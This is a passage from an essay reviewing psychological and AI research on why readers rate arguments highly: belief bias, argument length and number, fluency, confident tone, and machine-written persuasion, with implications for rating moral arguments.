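The two arguments have the same conclusion, the same tone and almost the same words, but only the first is valid. The premises of the second don't rule out just policies that also punish innocent people. If readers rate both equally, they have missed the flaw or don't mind it.

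If readers give the second a lower rating, however, they may be objecting to its opening premise, which is false because a tax can be unjust without punishing anyone. The experimenter would then wrongly credit them with noticing the bad inference. Experiments on logic usually solve this problem by telling readers to assume that the premises are true. In a moral argument, though, whether the premises are acceptable is a large part of what a reader normally judges, so this instruction makes the task less like ordinary reading.

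A matched good version also helps control for raters' dislike of a topic. Someone who dislikes all talk of punishment will presumably mark down both versions, so the difference between them still reflects the flaw. But some flawed arguments have no good version. Repairing the prisoner argument, for example, requires adding an unacceptable premise, so raters would probably score the repaired version lower than the original.

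Experimenters can also ask readers to point to the sentence where the argument goes wrong, or to write down their thoughts, as students did in the oral exam study. These explanations are imperfect evidence too, because a reader can reject an argument on instinct and look for a reason afterwards.

### Worse judgment or lower standards?

An experimenter can learn more from the planted flaw by also rewriting the arguments, so that readers accept or reject good and flawed arguments in both plain and polished versions. Polish might make readers worse at telling good arguments from flawed ones. It might also make them more willing to accept any argument. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory.

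The theory assumes that every argument gives a reader some impression of strength, and that the reader accepts it if the impression exceeds a cutoff. Let H be the share of good arguments that readers accept, and F the share of flawed ones. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from 50% on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is 0 if readers accept flawed arguments as often as good ones, and it rises as readers get better at telling the two apart. The criterion is 0 if readers are as likely to reject a good argument as to accept a flawed one. A negative value means they lean towards accepting.

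Here is an invented result:

| Version | Good accepted (H) | Flawed accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Polished | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

Readers accept more arguments, both good and flawed, but their sensitivity barely changes. A researcher who tested only flawed arguments would see acceptance rise from 30% to 50% and conclude that polish makes people worse at spotting bad reasoning, while one who tested only good arguments would conclude that polish helps people recognise good reasoning. Subtracting F from H doesn't work well either, because the gap shrinks from 40 points to 34 even though readers can tell the arguments apart almost as well as before. Trippas and colleagues warn that researchers who analyse raw acceptance rates too often report effects that aren't there.

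The criterion can fall because readers relaxed their standards or because polish made every argument look stronger by the same amount. Readers accept more bad arguments in both cases, and the formulas don't distinguish the two causes. The second cause is much like the style term in the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus that a text gets whether or not its reasoning is good.

The method needs a lot of data. If each of the four rates in the table came from 100 independent judgments, the margin of error on the change in sensitivity would be about ±0.5, so a substantial loss of sensitivity could go undetected. The simple formulas also hold only if impressions vary as much among flawed arguments as among good ones. To avoid relying on that assumption, Trippas and colleagues asked students how confident they were in each answer and used the replies to estimate the spread of impressions.

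### Readers who already agree

Besides style, the main alternative explanation for high ratings is that readers already agreed with the conclusion. In an experiment that rewrites the same argument in different styles, random assignment removes much of this problem, because each version should get a similar share of readers who like the conclusion. Random assignment does not help when the texts reach different verdicts, as the human and machine answers about pushing a man off a bridge often did.

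Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured how strongly a believable conclusion affects judgments of validity. Students at Plymouth Polytechnic read passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles and each containing two premises, and said whether a conclusion followed. In one problem, slightly reworded, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes.

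The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions were valid. Logic still mattered, since in all three experiments students accepted far more unbelievable conclusions when these were valid. In the second experiment, some students saw only the premises, without the article, and showed much the same bias toward believable conclusions, so the prose had not simply distracted people from the logic. In the third, the bias remained even though the researchers told students twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion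 followed from the passage.

Putting the third experiment's rates into the formulas gives a criterion of −0.89 for believable conclusions and 0.74 for unbelievable ones. The difference of 1.6 is about three times my hypothetical shift for polish above, so even a small imbalance in readers' opinions could be mistaken for an effect of style. Sensitivity is 0.90 for believable conclusions and 1.63 for unbelievable ones, as if people reason better about claims they reject. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a believable conclusion uncritically and check the logic only when the conclusion is unbelievable. They also considered a simpler explanation, that some students didn't understand that a conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them.

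Psychologists still disagree about whether the difference in sensitivity is real. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study by Dube and colleagues, which showed that the difference may be an artefact of unsuitable statistics. The typeface experiment used more careful measures and found only a small gap in sensitivity (0.57 against 0.76), while the criterion again differed widely (−0.62 against 0.14). The typeface did not detectably affect this difference in criterion. The safer conclusion is that belief makes people more lenient and may also make them less discerning.

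The reasons students gave in the second experiment are consistent with this. Among those who explained their answers, 29 accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected such an argument, only one mentioned both. Attending to the premises may have led students to the right answer, or they may have chosen an answer first and then cited whatever supported it. The researchers thought the recordings contained examples of both.

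Jarrett's *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic* (2018) describes an experiment in which Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues moved the test from dogs, cigarettes and millionaires to abortion. They first asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly students, for their views on abortion, and then gave them 36 syllogisms to judge. Some had neutral conclusions, while others had conclusions that favoured one side of the debate. Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid ones for it. The effect was modest but statistically reliable. It was larger among people with some training or experience in logic, though this is a correlation and may have causes other than the training. PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022) reports the same problem beyond students, in a study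 of policy arguments with a representative sample of 1,005 Swedish adults.

### What a study has to measure

To rule out agreement as the reason for a rating, researchers have to know what each reader thought of the conclusion before reading the argument. For claims about cigarettes, Evans and colleagues could ask 32 other people how believable the conclusions were. Readers differ too much on abortion or the punishment of criminals for that to work, so researchers have to ask the readers themselves, preferably some days earlier so that the question doesn't affect the ratings. Evans and colleagues criticised earlier studies for collecting judgments of belief and validity in the same session.

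Researchers should also ask readers after the text whether they accept the conclusion, and record this separately from how good they think the argument is. Researchers should not correct the ratings for this later answer. If polish persuades people, it changes their agreement, so correcting for agreement would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Each argument should have a matched counterpart for the opposite conclusion, and both should come in good and flawed versions, each written in plain and polished styles. Every reader will then see some conclusions they agree with and some they don't, and researchers can calculate sensitivity and the criterion separately for the two groups. If polish lowers the criterion by a similar amount in both, prior agreement can't explain the effect. If polish lowers it only for welcome conclusions, readers may be using polish as an excuse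 to accept what they already believed. Few studies will have enough readers to tell these patterns apart with confidence, because the design divides the judgments among eight kinds of text.

Researchers studying moral arguments also need to ask readers whether they believe the premises that a text leaves out. A reader who accepts the prisoner argument may have filled its gap with their own belief, rather than being swayed by its style or careless about its logic.

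## Do longer arguments rate higher because they say more?

People tend to rate long machine-written answers above short ones, which is why the organisers of chatbot rankings adjust for length. But a longer argument usually contains more reasons and facts, so readers may be right to prefer it. None of the studies below fully separates the effect of length from the effect of content. Most of them measured how far people changed their minds about a policy, or how much they trusted an answer to a factual question, so they offer only indirect evidence about ratings of moral arguments.

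### Words, reasons and factual claims

Suppose someone argues, "You should tell your sister that her husband has gambled away their savings, because she would want to know." Each sentence in the table would make this argument longer.

| Added sentence | New reason? | New factual claims? |
|---|---|---|
| "When one reflects carefully on the situation, it is clear that she would want to know." | No | No |
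| "People also have a right to know what happens to their own money." | Yes | No |
| "He has lost £30,000 since March, and the bank has refused him a loan." | No | Two |

Only the padding in the top row is purely a surface feature, because it doesn't change the premises. The right to know is a new premise, and readers may have good reason to rate the argument higher because of it. The sum of money shows how much is at stake but isn't a separate reason to tell the sister.

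Readers can also respond to the number of reasons without weighing them. Someone who sees nine numbered points and thinks "there must be something in this" would think the same of nine bad ones. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) discusses this rule of thumb, that length implies strength. People who follow it will find long messages more persuasive than short ones, regardless of content.

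### Nine arguments or three

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, tested when people rely on the number of arguments. Students read either three or nine arguments for requiring a comprehensive exam before graduation, and the arguments were either strong or weak. Some students believed the exam might affect them personally, and others had no stake in it.

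Students with no stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a stake agreed more when given additional strong arguments, but not when given additional weak ones.

The elaboration likelihood model explains the difference by how much thought people give to a message. Someone who doesn't care about the exam may take the number of points as a sign that the proposal is well supported. This reader hardly examines the arguments, so nine weak ones work as well as nine strong ones. A student who may have to sit the exam reads each argument and thinks of objections to the weak ones, so adding six more weak arguments gives that student more to object to.

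People with little interest in a topic may use the number of arguments as a cue, but they don't always do so. Chaiken (1980) varied both the number of arguments and how likeable their author seemed. Uninvolved people were more persuaded by the likeable author, but the number of arguments made no difference to them. A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three, and raised students' involvement by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect.

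It is also unclear what "strong" means here. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken point out in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that Petty and Cacioppo did not distinguish how desirable a claimed benefit was from how probable the argument made it. Adding a strong argument could therefore mean adding another attractive benefit rather than a well-supported inference.

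If the 1984 result carries over to moral arguments, the number of reasons should matter most to readers with little at stake. A paid rater who scores forty arguments about strangers' dilemmas is much like a student who will never have to take the exam, while someone deciding whether to move their mother into a care home is more like a student who may have to. Scores from paid raters could then overstate how much a long list of weak reasons would impress the people who need the advice. This is an inference from a study of agreement with an exam policy, in which nobody rated a moral argument.

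### Longer replies on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired each of 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, then estimated how nine features of the post and the reply predicted success. Reply length was the strongest positive predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.46.

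Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.46 means that the longer reply's odds of success are 1.46 times as high, with the other features held equal, but its chance of success rises by less than 46%. The comparison is presumably between replies one standard deviation apart in length, since Chen and colleagues scaled features this way in a related analysis. Half the replies in this collection succeeded, so a typical reply had odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds to 1.46 to 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 59%. If only 10% of replies had succeeded, the same odds ratio would raise the chance from 10% to 14%.

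The data are observational, because the people who wrote the replies chose how long to make them. Someone who writes six paragraphs may know more about the subject than someone who writes two sentences, or may have answered more of the poster's points. Pairing replies to the same post removes differences between posters and topics, but not between the people who replied. The selection of replies may also favour long ones, because the researchers counted a reply as successful only if it earned a delta without further discussion. A short reply that opened a conversation and changed the poster's mind later could therefore count as a failure.

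Two other results suggest that posters wanted content as well as length. Replies did better when they included a link (odds ratio 1.16) and when they used words that the original post had not (1.15). In a larger analysis with 40 features, word count no longer predicted success for human readers. Length may still matter, because the analysis included other features that increase with length, such as the number of sentences and paragraphs, and these may have accounted for some of its effect.

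Eight language models, each playing the original poster, also favoured longer replies (odds ratio 1.36). They agreed only slightly with the real posters about which replies deserved a delta, so a shared preference for length does not make a model a good substitute for a human judge.

This forum's posts are closer to moral argument than the material in most studies of length. A model classified 44.7% of them as claims about value, a category that includes claims about what is morally right or wrong. But Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of length across all posts together, so it could be weaker or stronger for moral claims. They also measured whether replies changed the poster's mind, and a poster might admire a reply without awarding it a delta.

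### Longer explanations of right and wrong answers

Factual questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a longer text helps people judge correctly or only makes them more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a model's answer, and asked them for the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from academic tests and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2.

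In one experiment, 179 people saw answers in three lengths. The shortest had about nine words and stated the answer and the model's confidence in it, but gave no reasons. Short explanations had about 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had 64 to 115. Different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths, so hard questions were not paired with one length more often than another.

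People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and trusted answers with long explanations most. The researchers report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't.

Longer explanations made people readier to accept an answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person would give a random correct answer a higher probability of being right than a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

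The long explanations had some substance. They described the physics of a collision, for example, or cited a principle. But each model produced its answer before the explanation, and it explained wrong answers as well as right ones. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to tell the difference. Readers face the same difficulty with a one-sided moral argument, where a user chooses the conclusion and the model supplies the reasons. They may do better there, because judging whether a promise matters more than a friend's safety takes no training in physics. However, they can't look up the answer afterwards and learn which kinds of explanation misled them.

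### How much of a machine's persuasiveness is volume?

Two sets of experiments with UK adults show how much a machine's persuasiveness depends on the amount of information it provides. In both, people rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a persuader.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 people. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence, and counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional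 claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

More claims also meant more errors. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a side effect of saying more, but people didn't penalise the models for them either.

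The researchers randomised the instruction to inform, so the instruction caused the extra persuasion. It is unclear how much of that effect came from the claims themselves, because the instruction may also have made the writing more serious or kept it closer to the topic.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing volume directly. They tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters still lost, so the researchers invited them back. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write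 at about the debaters' speed and length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, and any true difference between them is unlikely to exceed about 1.7 points. So the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders depended on how much it could write and how fast.

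The restriction made the AI write fewer words, take longer to reply and make fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the drop in claims mattered most. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and when the analysis included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

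However, the tie suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length, over slightly longer conversations, yet it persuaded people no better. Perhaps the debaters compensated for making fewer claims by choosing better facts or using other skills.

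After the conversation, people also rated how strong their partner's arguments were, which is the closest measure in these experiments to a quality rating. The restriction lowered this rating by about 12 points out of 100. It lowered people's sense of having learned something by the same amount, but their enjoyment and feeling of being understood by only about half as much. People therefore thought the AI's arguments were better when it could write more. The experiment can't show whether they were right, because the longer messages did contain more.

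Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of the number of claims, and their data do not favour one over another. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make it more likely that one suits the listener. Or people might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as uninvolved students did in 1984. The last explanation would be the most troubling for anyone who relies on the ratings, but one result counts against it. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with little thought should fade sooner, yet five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This evidence is weak because both remaining effects were small, 1.9 points for the AI and 0.4 for the humans.

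### Facts in moral arguments

The positions in these conversations were about policies, and people often oppose a policy because they lack information about it. But some moral disagreements don't come from missing information. For example, two people can know everything about how an animal lives and dies on a farm and still disagree about whether killing it is wrong.

The researchers' count would also miss much of what a moral argument contains. "People have a right to know what happens to their own money" is a premise, but a fact-checker has nothing to look up, so it isn't counted. A moral argument could therefore contain many good reasons and score close to zero. In the 2025 experiments, appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But those experiments were about policy debates, so they don't show that facts would persuade people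 about a question such as whether to break a promise to a dying friend.

Answer length did not predict agreement in Garcia and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, but the answers were only a few sentences long. Readers might still think a 400-word moral argument is better than a 100-word one.

The persuasive effects of conversations also probably overstate the effect of length in written arguments. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it discussed an issue with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. In a conversation, a model can respond to the listener's objections, so its extra words are more likely to be relevant, whereas people who rate moral arguments usually read a fixed text.

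### When more information is a good reason to be persuaded

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation relies on deceiving them. By this standard, people who find a longer argument better because it contains more true and relevant information have judged it properly, and it would be odd to call them biased for changing their minds.

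The reasons in most everyday moral arguments support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so several reasons can support it better than one. Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1 to 1, and each of three independent reasons should double the odds that the conclusion is right. The odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If the three reasons are the same reason in different words, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. A reader who counts the restatements separately ends up 22 percentage points too confident.

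Before accepting that a longer argument deserves its higher rating, someone has to check that its reasons are distinct and its factual claims are true. Audiences in the 2026 experiments were very bad at checking the claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

True claims may not support an argument's conclusion. The prisoner argument could include a dozen more accurate facts about how drug trials in prisons speed up research and still have the same gap in its reasoning. Those facts might support a different argument about the benefits of such trials, but that argument would need its own premise about when benefits justify using people against their will.

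The checker also needs to know what the writer left out. A person who offers nine reasons may have considered both sides and found more reasons on one. A model assigned a conclusion to defend will give reasons for that side only, and it could often produce nine for the opposite conclusion too. Readers can then infer little about which side is right from the number of reasons, even if every reason is true and relevant.

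A fairly simple experiment could test whether readers distinguish added substance from added length. Researchers would write several 200-word versions of a 100-word moral argument. One would add only padding, another a good new reason, another a restatement of the original reason, and another some true but irrelevant facts. If readers rated only the version with the new reason above the original, they would be rewarding the added reason rather than the length. If all the longer versions gained about equally, readers would be rewarding length whatever it contained.

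## Does fluent, confident or emotional wording make an argument seem stronger?

Someone arguing that you should tell your sister about her husband's gambling because she would want to know could use simpler words, express more certainty, or call the husband's behaviour a cruel betrayal, all without changing the argument's length much. Experiments suggest that all three kinds of change can affect readers, but the effects are mostly modest, and researchers who tested again for one of the best known did not find it. Hardly any of this research used moral arguments. Most of it tested trivia statements, application essays, answers to practical questions and textbook fallacies.

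### When easy reading feels like truth

Wänke and Hansen (2015) write in *Relative Processing Fluency* that processing fluency, or ease of reading, affects "a wide range of judgments". People like things more when they are easy to perceive, and are more likely to think a statement is true when it is easy to read. As Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) write, "When thoughts flow smoothly, people nod along." The usual explanation is that ease of reading gives readers a vague sense that all is well, and they credit this feeling to the claim because they don't know where it came from.

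It is reasonable to treat ease as a sign of truth, because a claim is usually easier to take in if it is coherent, fits what the reader knows or is widely accepted, and each of these is some evidence for it. Readers go wrong when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear typeface, and they don't notice. Belief can also make a claim easier to read. In experiments on factual statements, people found those they knew to be true easier to read than those they knew to be false. Likewise, someone who already agrees with a moral conclusion may find the argument for it easy to read.

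Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read without changing their wording. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier-to-read ones true significantly more often.

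The effect was small (d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of an easy statement would be higher than a random rating of a hard one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Even that small effect is now in doubt. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which colour contrast made no difference to judged truth, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. They also found no sign that ease matters most when it comes as a surprise after several hard-to-read statements, as a later version of the theory holds. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

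Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has much better support. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements as more truthful when they had encountered them before, by about 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the inflated results that small studies tend to produce. A machine-written essay that announces its conclusion, restates it under every heading and repeats it at the end might make that conclusion seem truer in the same way. However, people in these studies judged separate statements, and a reader who sees a conclusion five times in one essay may recognise that it is only being repeated.

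Readers can also learn to distrust ease of processing. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposed that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have usually found the two together. In one experiment, a learning phase changed the relationship between ease and truth, and this tendency reversed. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that this relearning is harder when the ease comes from repetition than when it comes from colour contrast. People who keep meeting smooth but badly reasoned machine text might therefore stop judging it more favourably for being smooth. But they would need feedback about which texts were badly reasoned, and they have no reliable source of it for moral arguments.

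### Do long words impress readers?

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he then tested whether the tactic works.

In the first experiment, 71 students each read one excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, and others read a version with either a third or all of its nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original averaged 0.67, the version with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and the version with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

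A thesaurus often suggests words that don't quite fit, so the readers may have been objecting to bad writing rather than to long words. To test this, Oppenheimer took a sociology abstract full of long words and used a thesaurus to substitute shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the author as more intelligent than readers of the original did (4.80 against 4.26 out of 7; d = 0.44), which would be unexpected if mechanical replacement always spoiled a text.

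In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who knew the author rated his intelligence at 6.5 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after reading the more complex one. Those who thought the author was anonymous gave ratings of 4.7 and 4.0. Descartes' name raised the ratings by about 1.7 points on average, roughly twice as much as the simpler wording did.

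The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It describes the difference between the three versions of the application as significant at the 5% level, but the test result it reports (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a probability of about 9%. A separate test for a steady decline from simple to complex is just significant. By the usual two-sided standard, the Descartes result narrowly misses the 5% threshold and the sociology result falls almost exactly on it. All three experiments found an effect in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance alone unless other attempts went unpublished, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

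These students rated applicants and authors but were not asked how good an argument was. The two kinds of judgment are related, since weak arguments lowered the author's rating in the Missouri exam experiment. But plain wording might also help readers find faults. In the typeface experiment by Trippas and colleagues, students were better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones when the type was easy to read. Clear prose could therefore raise the rating of a good moral argument and lower that of a bad one. Oppenheimer found that long words hurt good and poor essays alike, but he had only 71 readers for 18 texts, or about four per text, so he had little chance of detecting a difference in the effect.

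### Machine arguments can be harder to read

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) compared arguments by people and by language models of the time, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The machine arguments were about as persuasive as the human ones, even though they were harder to read, with more complex vocabulary and grammar. This suggests that ease of reading does not explain why people rate machine-written arguments well. The machine arguments also used more moral language, both positive and negative, but their emotional content did not differ significantly from that of the human arguments.

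This is good evidence against the idea that machine arguments succeed only because they are easy to read. It is weaker evidence that fluency has no effect, because nobody varied the complexity while holding the rest of the argument fixed. Difficult wording may have made the models' arguments less persuasive, and the moral language or better reasons may have made up for it. Carrasco-Farré also measured complexity from the text rather than from readers' experience, and a long sentence in a sensible order can be easier to follow than three short ones that don't connect.

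### Sounding sure

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In experiments that Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, participants compared two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme estimates and to think that adviser knew more, even though those estimates were overconfident.

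Confidence can make a source less credible once listeners learn that the source was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that a mistake hurt a court witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than when the witness had been unsure of it. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible. People apparently consider whether a witness's confidence matches the witness's accuracy.

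A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this correction depends on finding the error. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and half are blusterers, and both kinds always sound sure. The careful ones are right 90% of the time and the blusterers 50%. A listener who can't tell which kind an adviser is should give a firm claim a 70% chance of being true. If the listener learns that one such claim was false, the chance that the adviser is careful falls from 50% to about 17%, and the next claim should get about a 57% chance of being true. A listener who never learns of the mistake has no reason to move from 70%.

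Readers may never discover that a confident moral claim is wrong. If a writer firmly states that a promise to a dying friend outweighs the interests of the friend's children, no later event will disprove it. Readers may instead judge the claim by their own opinions. Those who reject it will trust the writer less for being confidently wrong, while those who accept it will think the confidence was justified. The loss of trust would then depend on whether readers already agreed, and would do little to expose bad reasoning. It should work better as a check on factual premises, such as a claim about how many prisoners reoffend, if somebody looks them up.

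Removing a word such as "probably" makes the claim itself stronger as well as the tone more confident, so a reader who rates the confident version lower may doubt the claim rather than dislike the tone.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what happens when raters have facts to check. They asked five language models, now long superseded, to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer practical questions such as how to make sloe gin. In a hidden instruction, they told the models to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Paid raters, who were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for several kinds of error.

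The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. The table gives the share of answers containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Raters reported an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

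Raters reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as in the hesitant ones, while the researchers found them about twice as often. Raters also overlooked more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented information from the user's request. They reported this in 2.6% of assertive answers, but the researchers found it in 19.3%.

The researchers' own figures are rough, because they checked only about 300 answers for each kind of error, or around 60 for each of the five writing styles, and they knew what they expected to find. The true error rates of assertive and hesitant answers may therefore differ less than the table shows. The instructions also tended to make hesitant answers shorter, with fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they had fewer errors. Yet raters reported more errors in them. The hesitant tone seems to have made raters suspicious, or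 the assertive tone to have made them feel no need to check.

Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, because people may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

In the same experiment, the researchers told models to write in either simple or complex language. The complex answers got slightly higher quality scores, which seems at odds with Oppenheimer's results. One possible reason is that the models were told to use technical terms "as if you are an expert", and a model can choose a technical term that fits, whereas a thesaurus program picks the longest word. The researchers also counted fewer factual errors in the complex answers, so raters may have had good reason to prefer them.

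Another of their tests suggests that raters' general impressions affect their judgments of particular faults. When raters saw an answer that belonged to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although an irrelevant answer can be accurate. In the same way, a reader who finds a moral conclusion repellent might report faulty reasoning without having found a fault, even when asked to score the logic separately.

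A confident tone could also affect how people see the writer. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* and found that those who considered chatbots more intelligent and likeable also tended to consider them more morally capable. The participants only imagined asking for advice, and the survey did not vary how the advice was written, so it can't show whether a confident tone contributes to this impression.

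### Emotional wording and fallacies

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether wording hides bad reasoning. It started with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, covering five kinds of fallacy, including attacks on a person instead of their claim and unsupported conclusions about cause and effect. Four language models rewrote the arguments to add emotion, producing 800 new versions. Each version added a personal story, added a vivid mental image, or replaced neutral words with emotionally loaded ones.

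To keep the fallacies constant, the researchers told the models to preserve each argument's content and reasoning. In a trial with eight models, two students compared 200 rewritten arguments with the originals and judged that 89% had the same reasoning. The researchers then dropped one of the four rewriting methods, vivid language, because it often changed the reasoning, and kept four of the models that had done well. In the trial, those models almost always preserved the reasoning with the other three methods, though each combination of model and method had only a handful of examples.

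For the main experiment, the researchers divided the 1,000 arguments into 20 batches, and three people judged each batch, so there were at most 60 participants. All were native English speakers with some higher education. For each argument, they named the fallacy or chose "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

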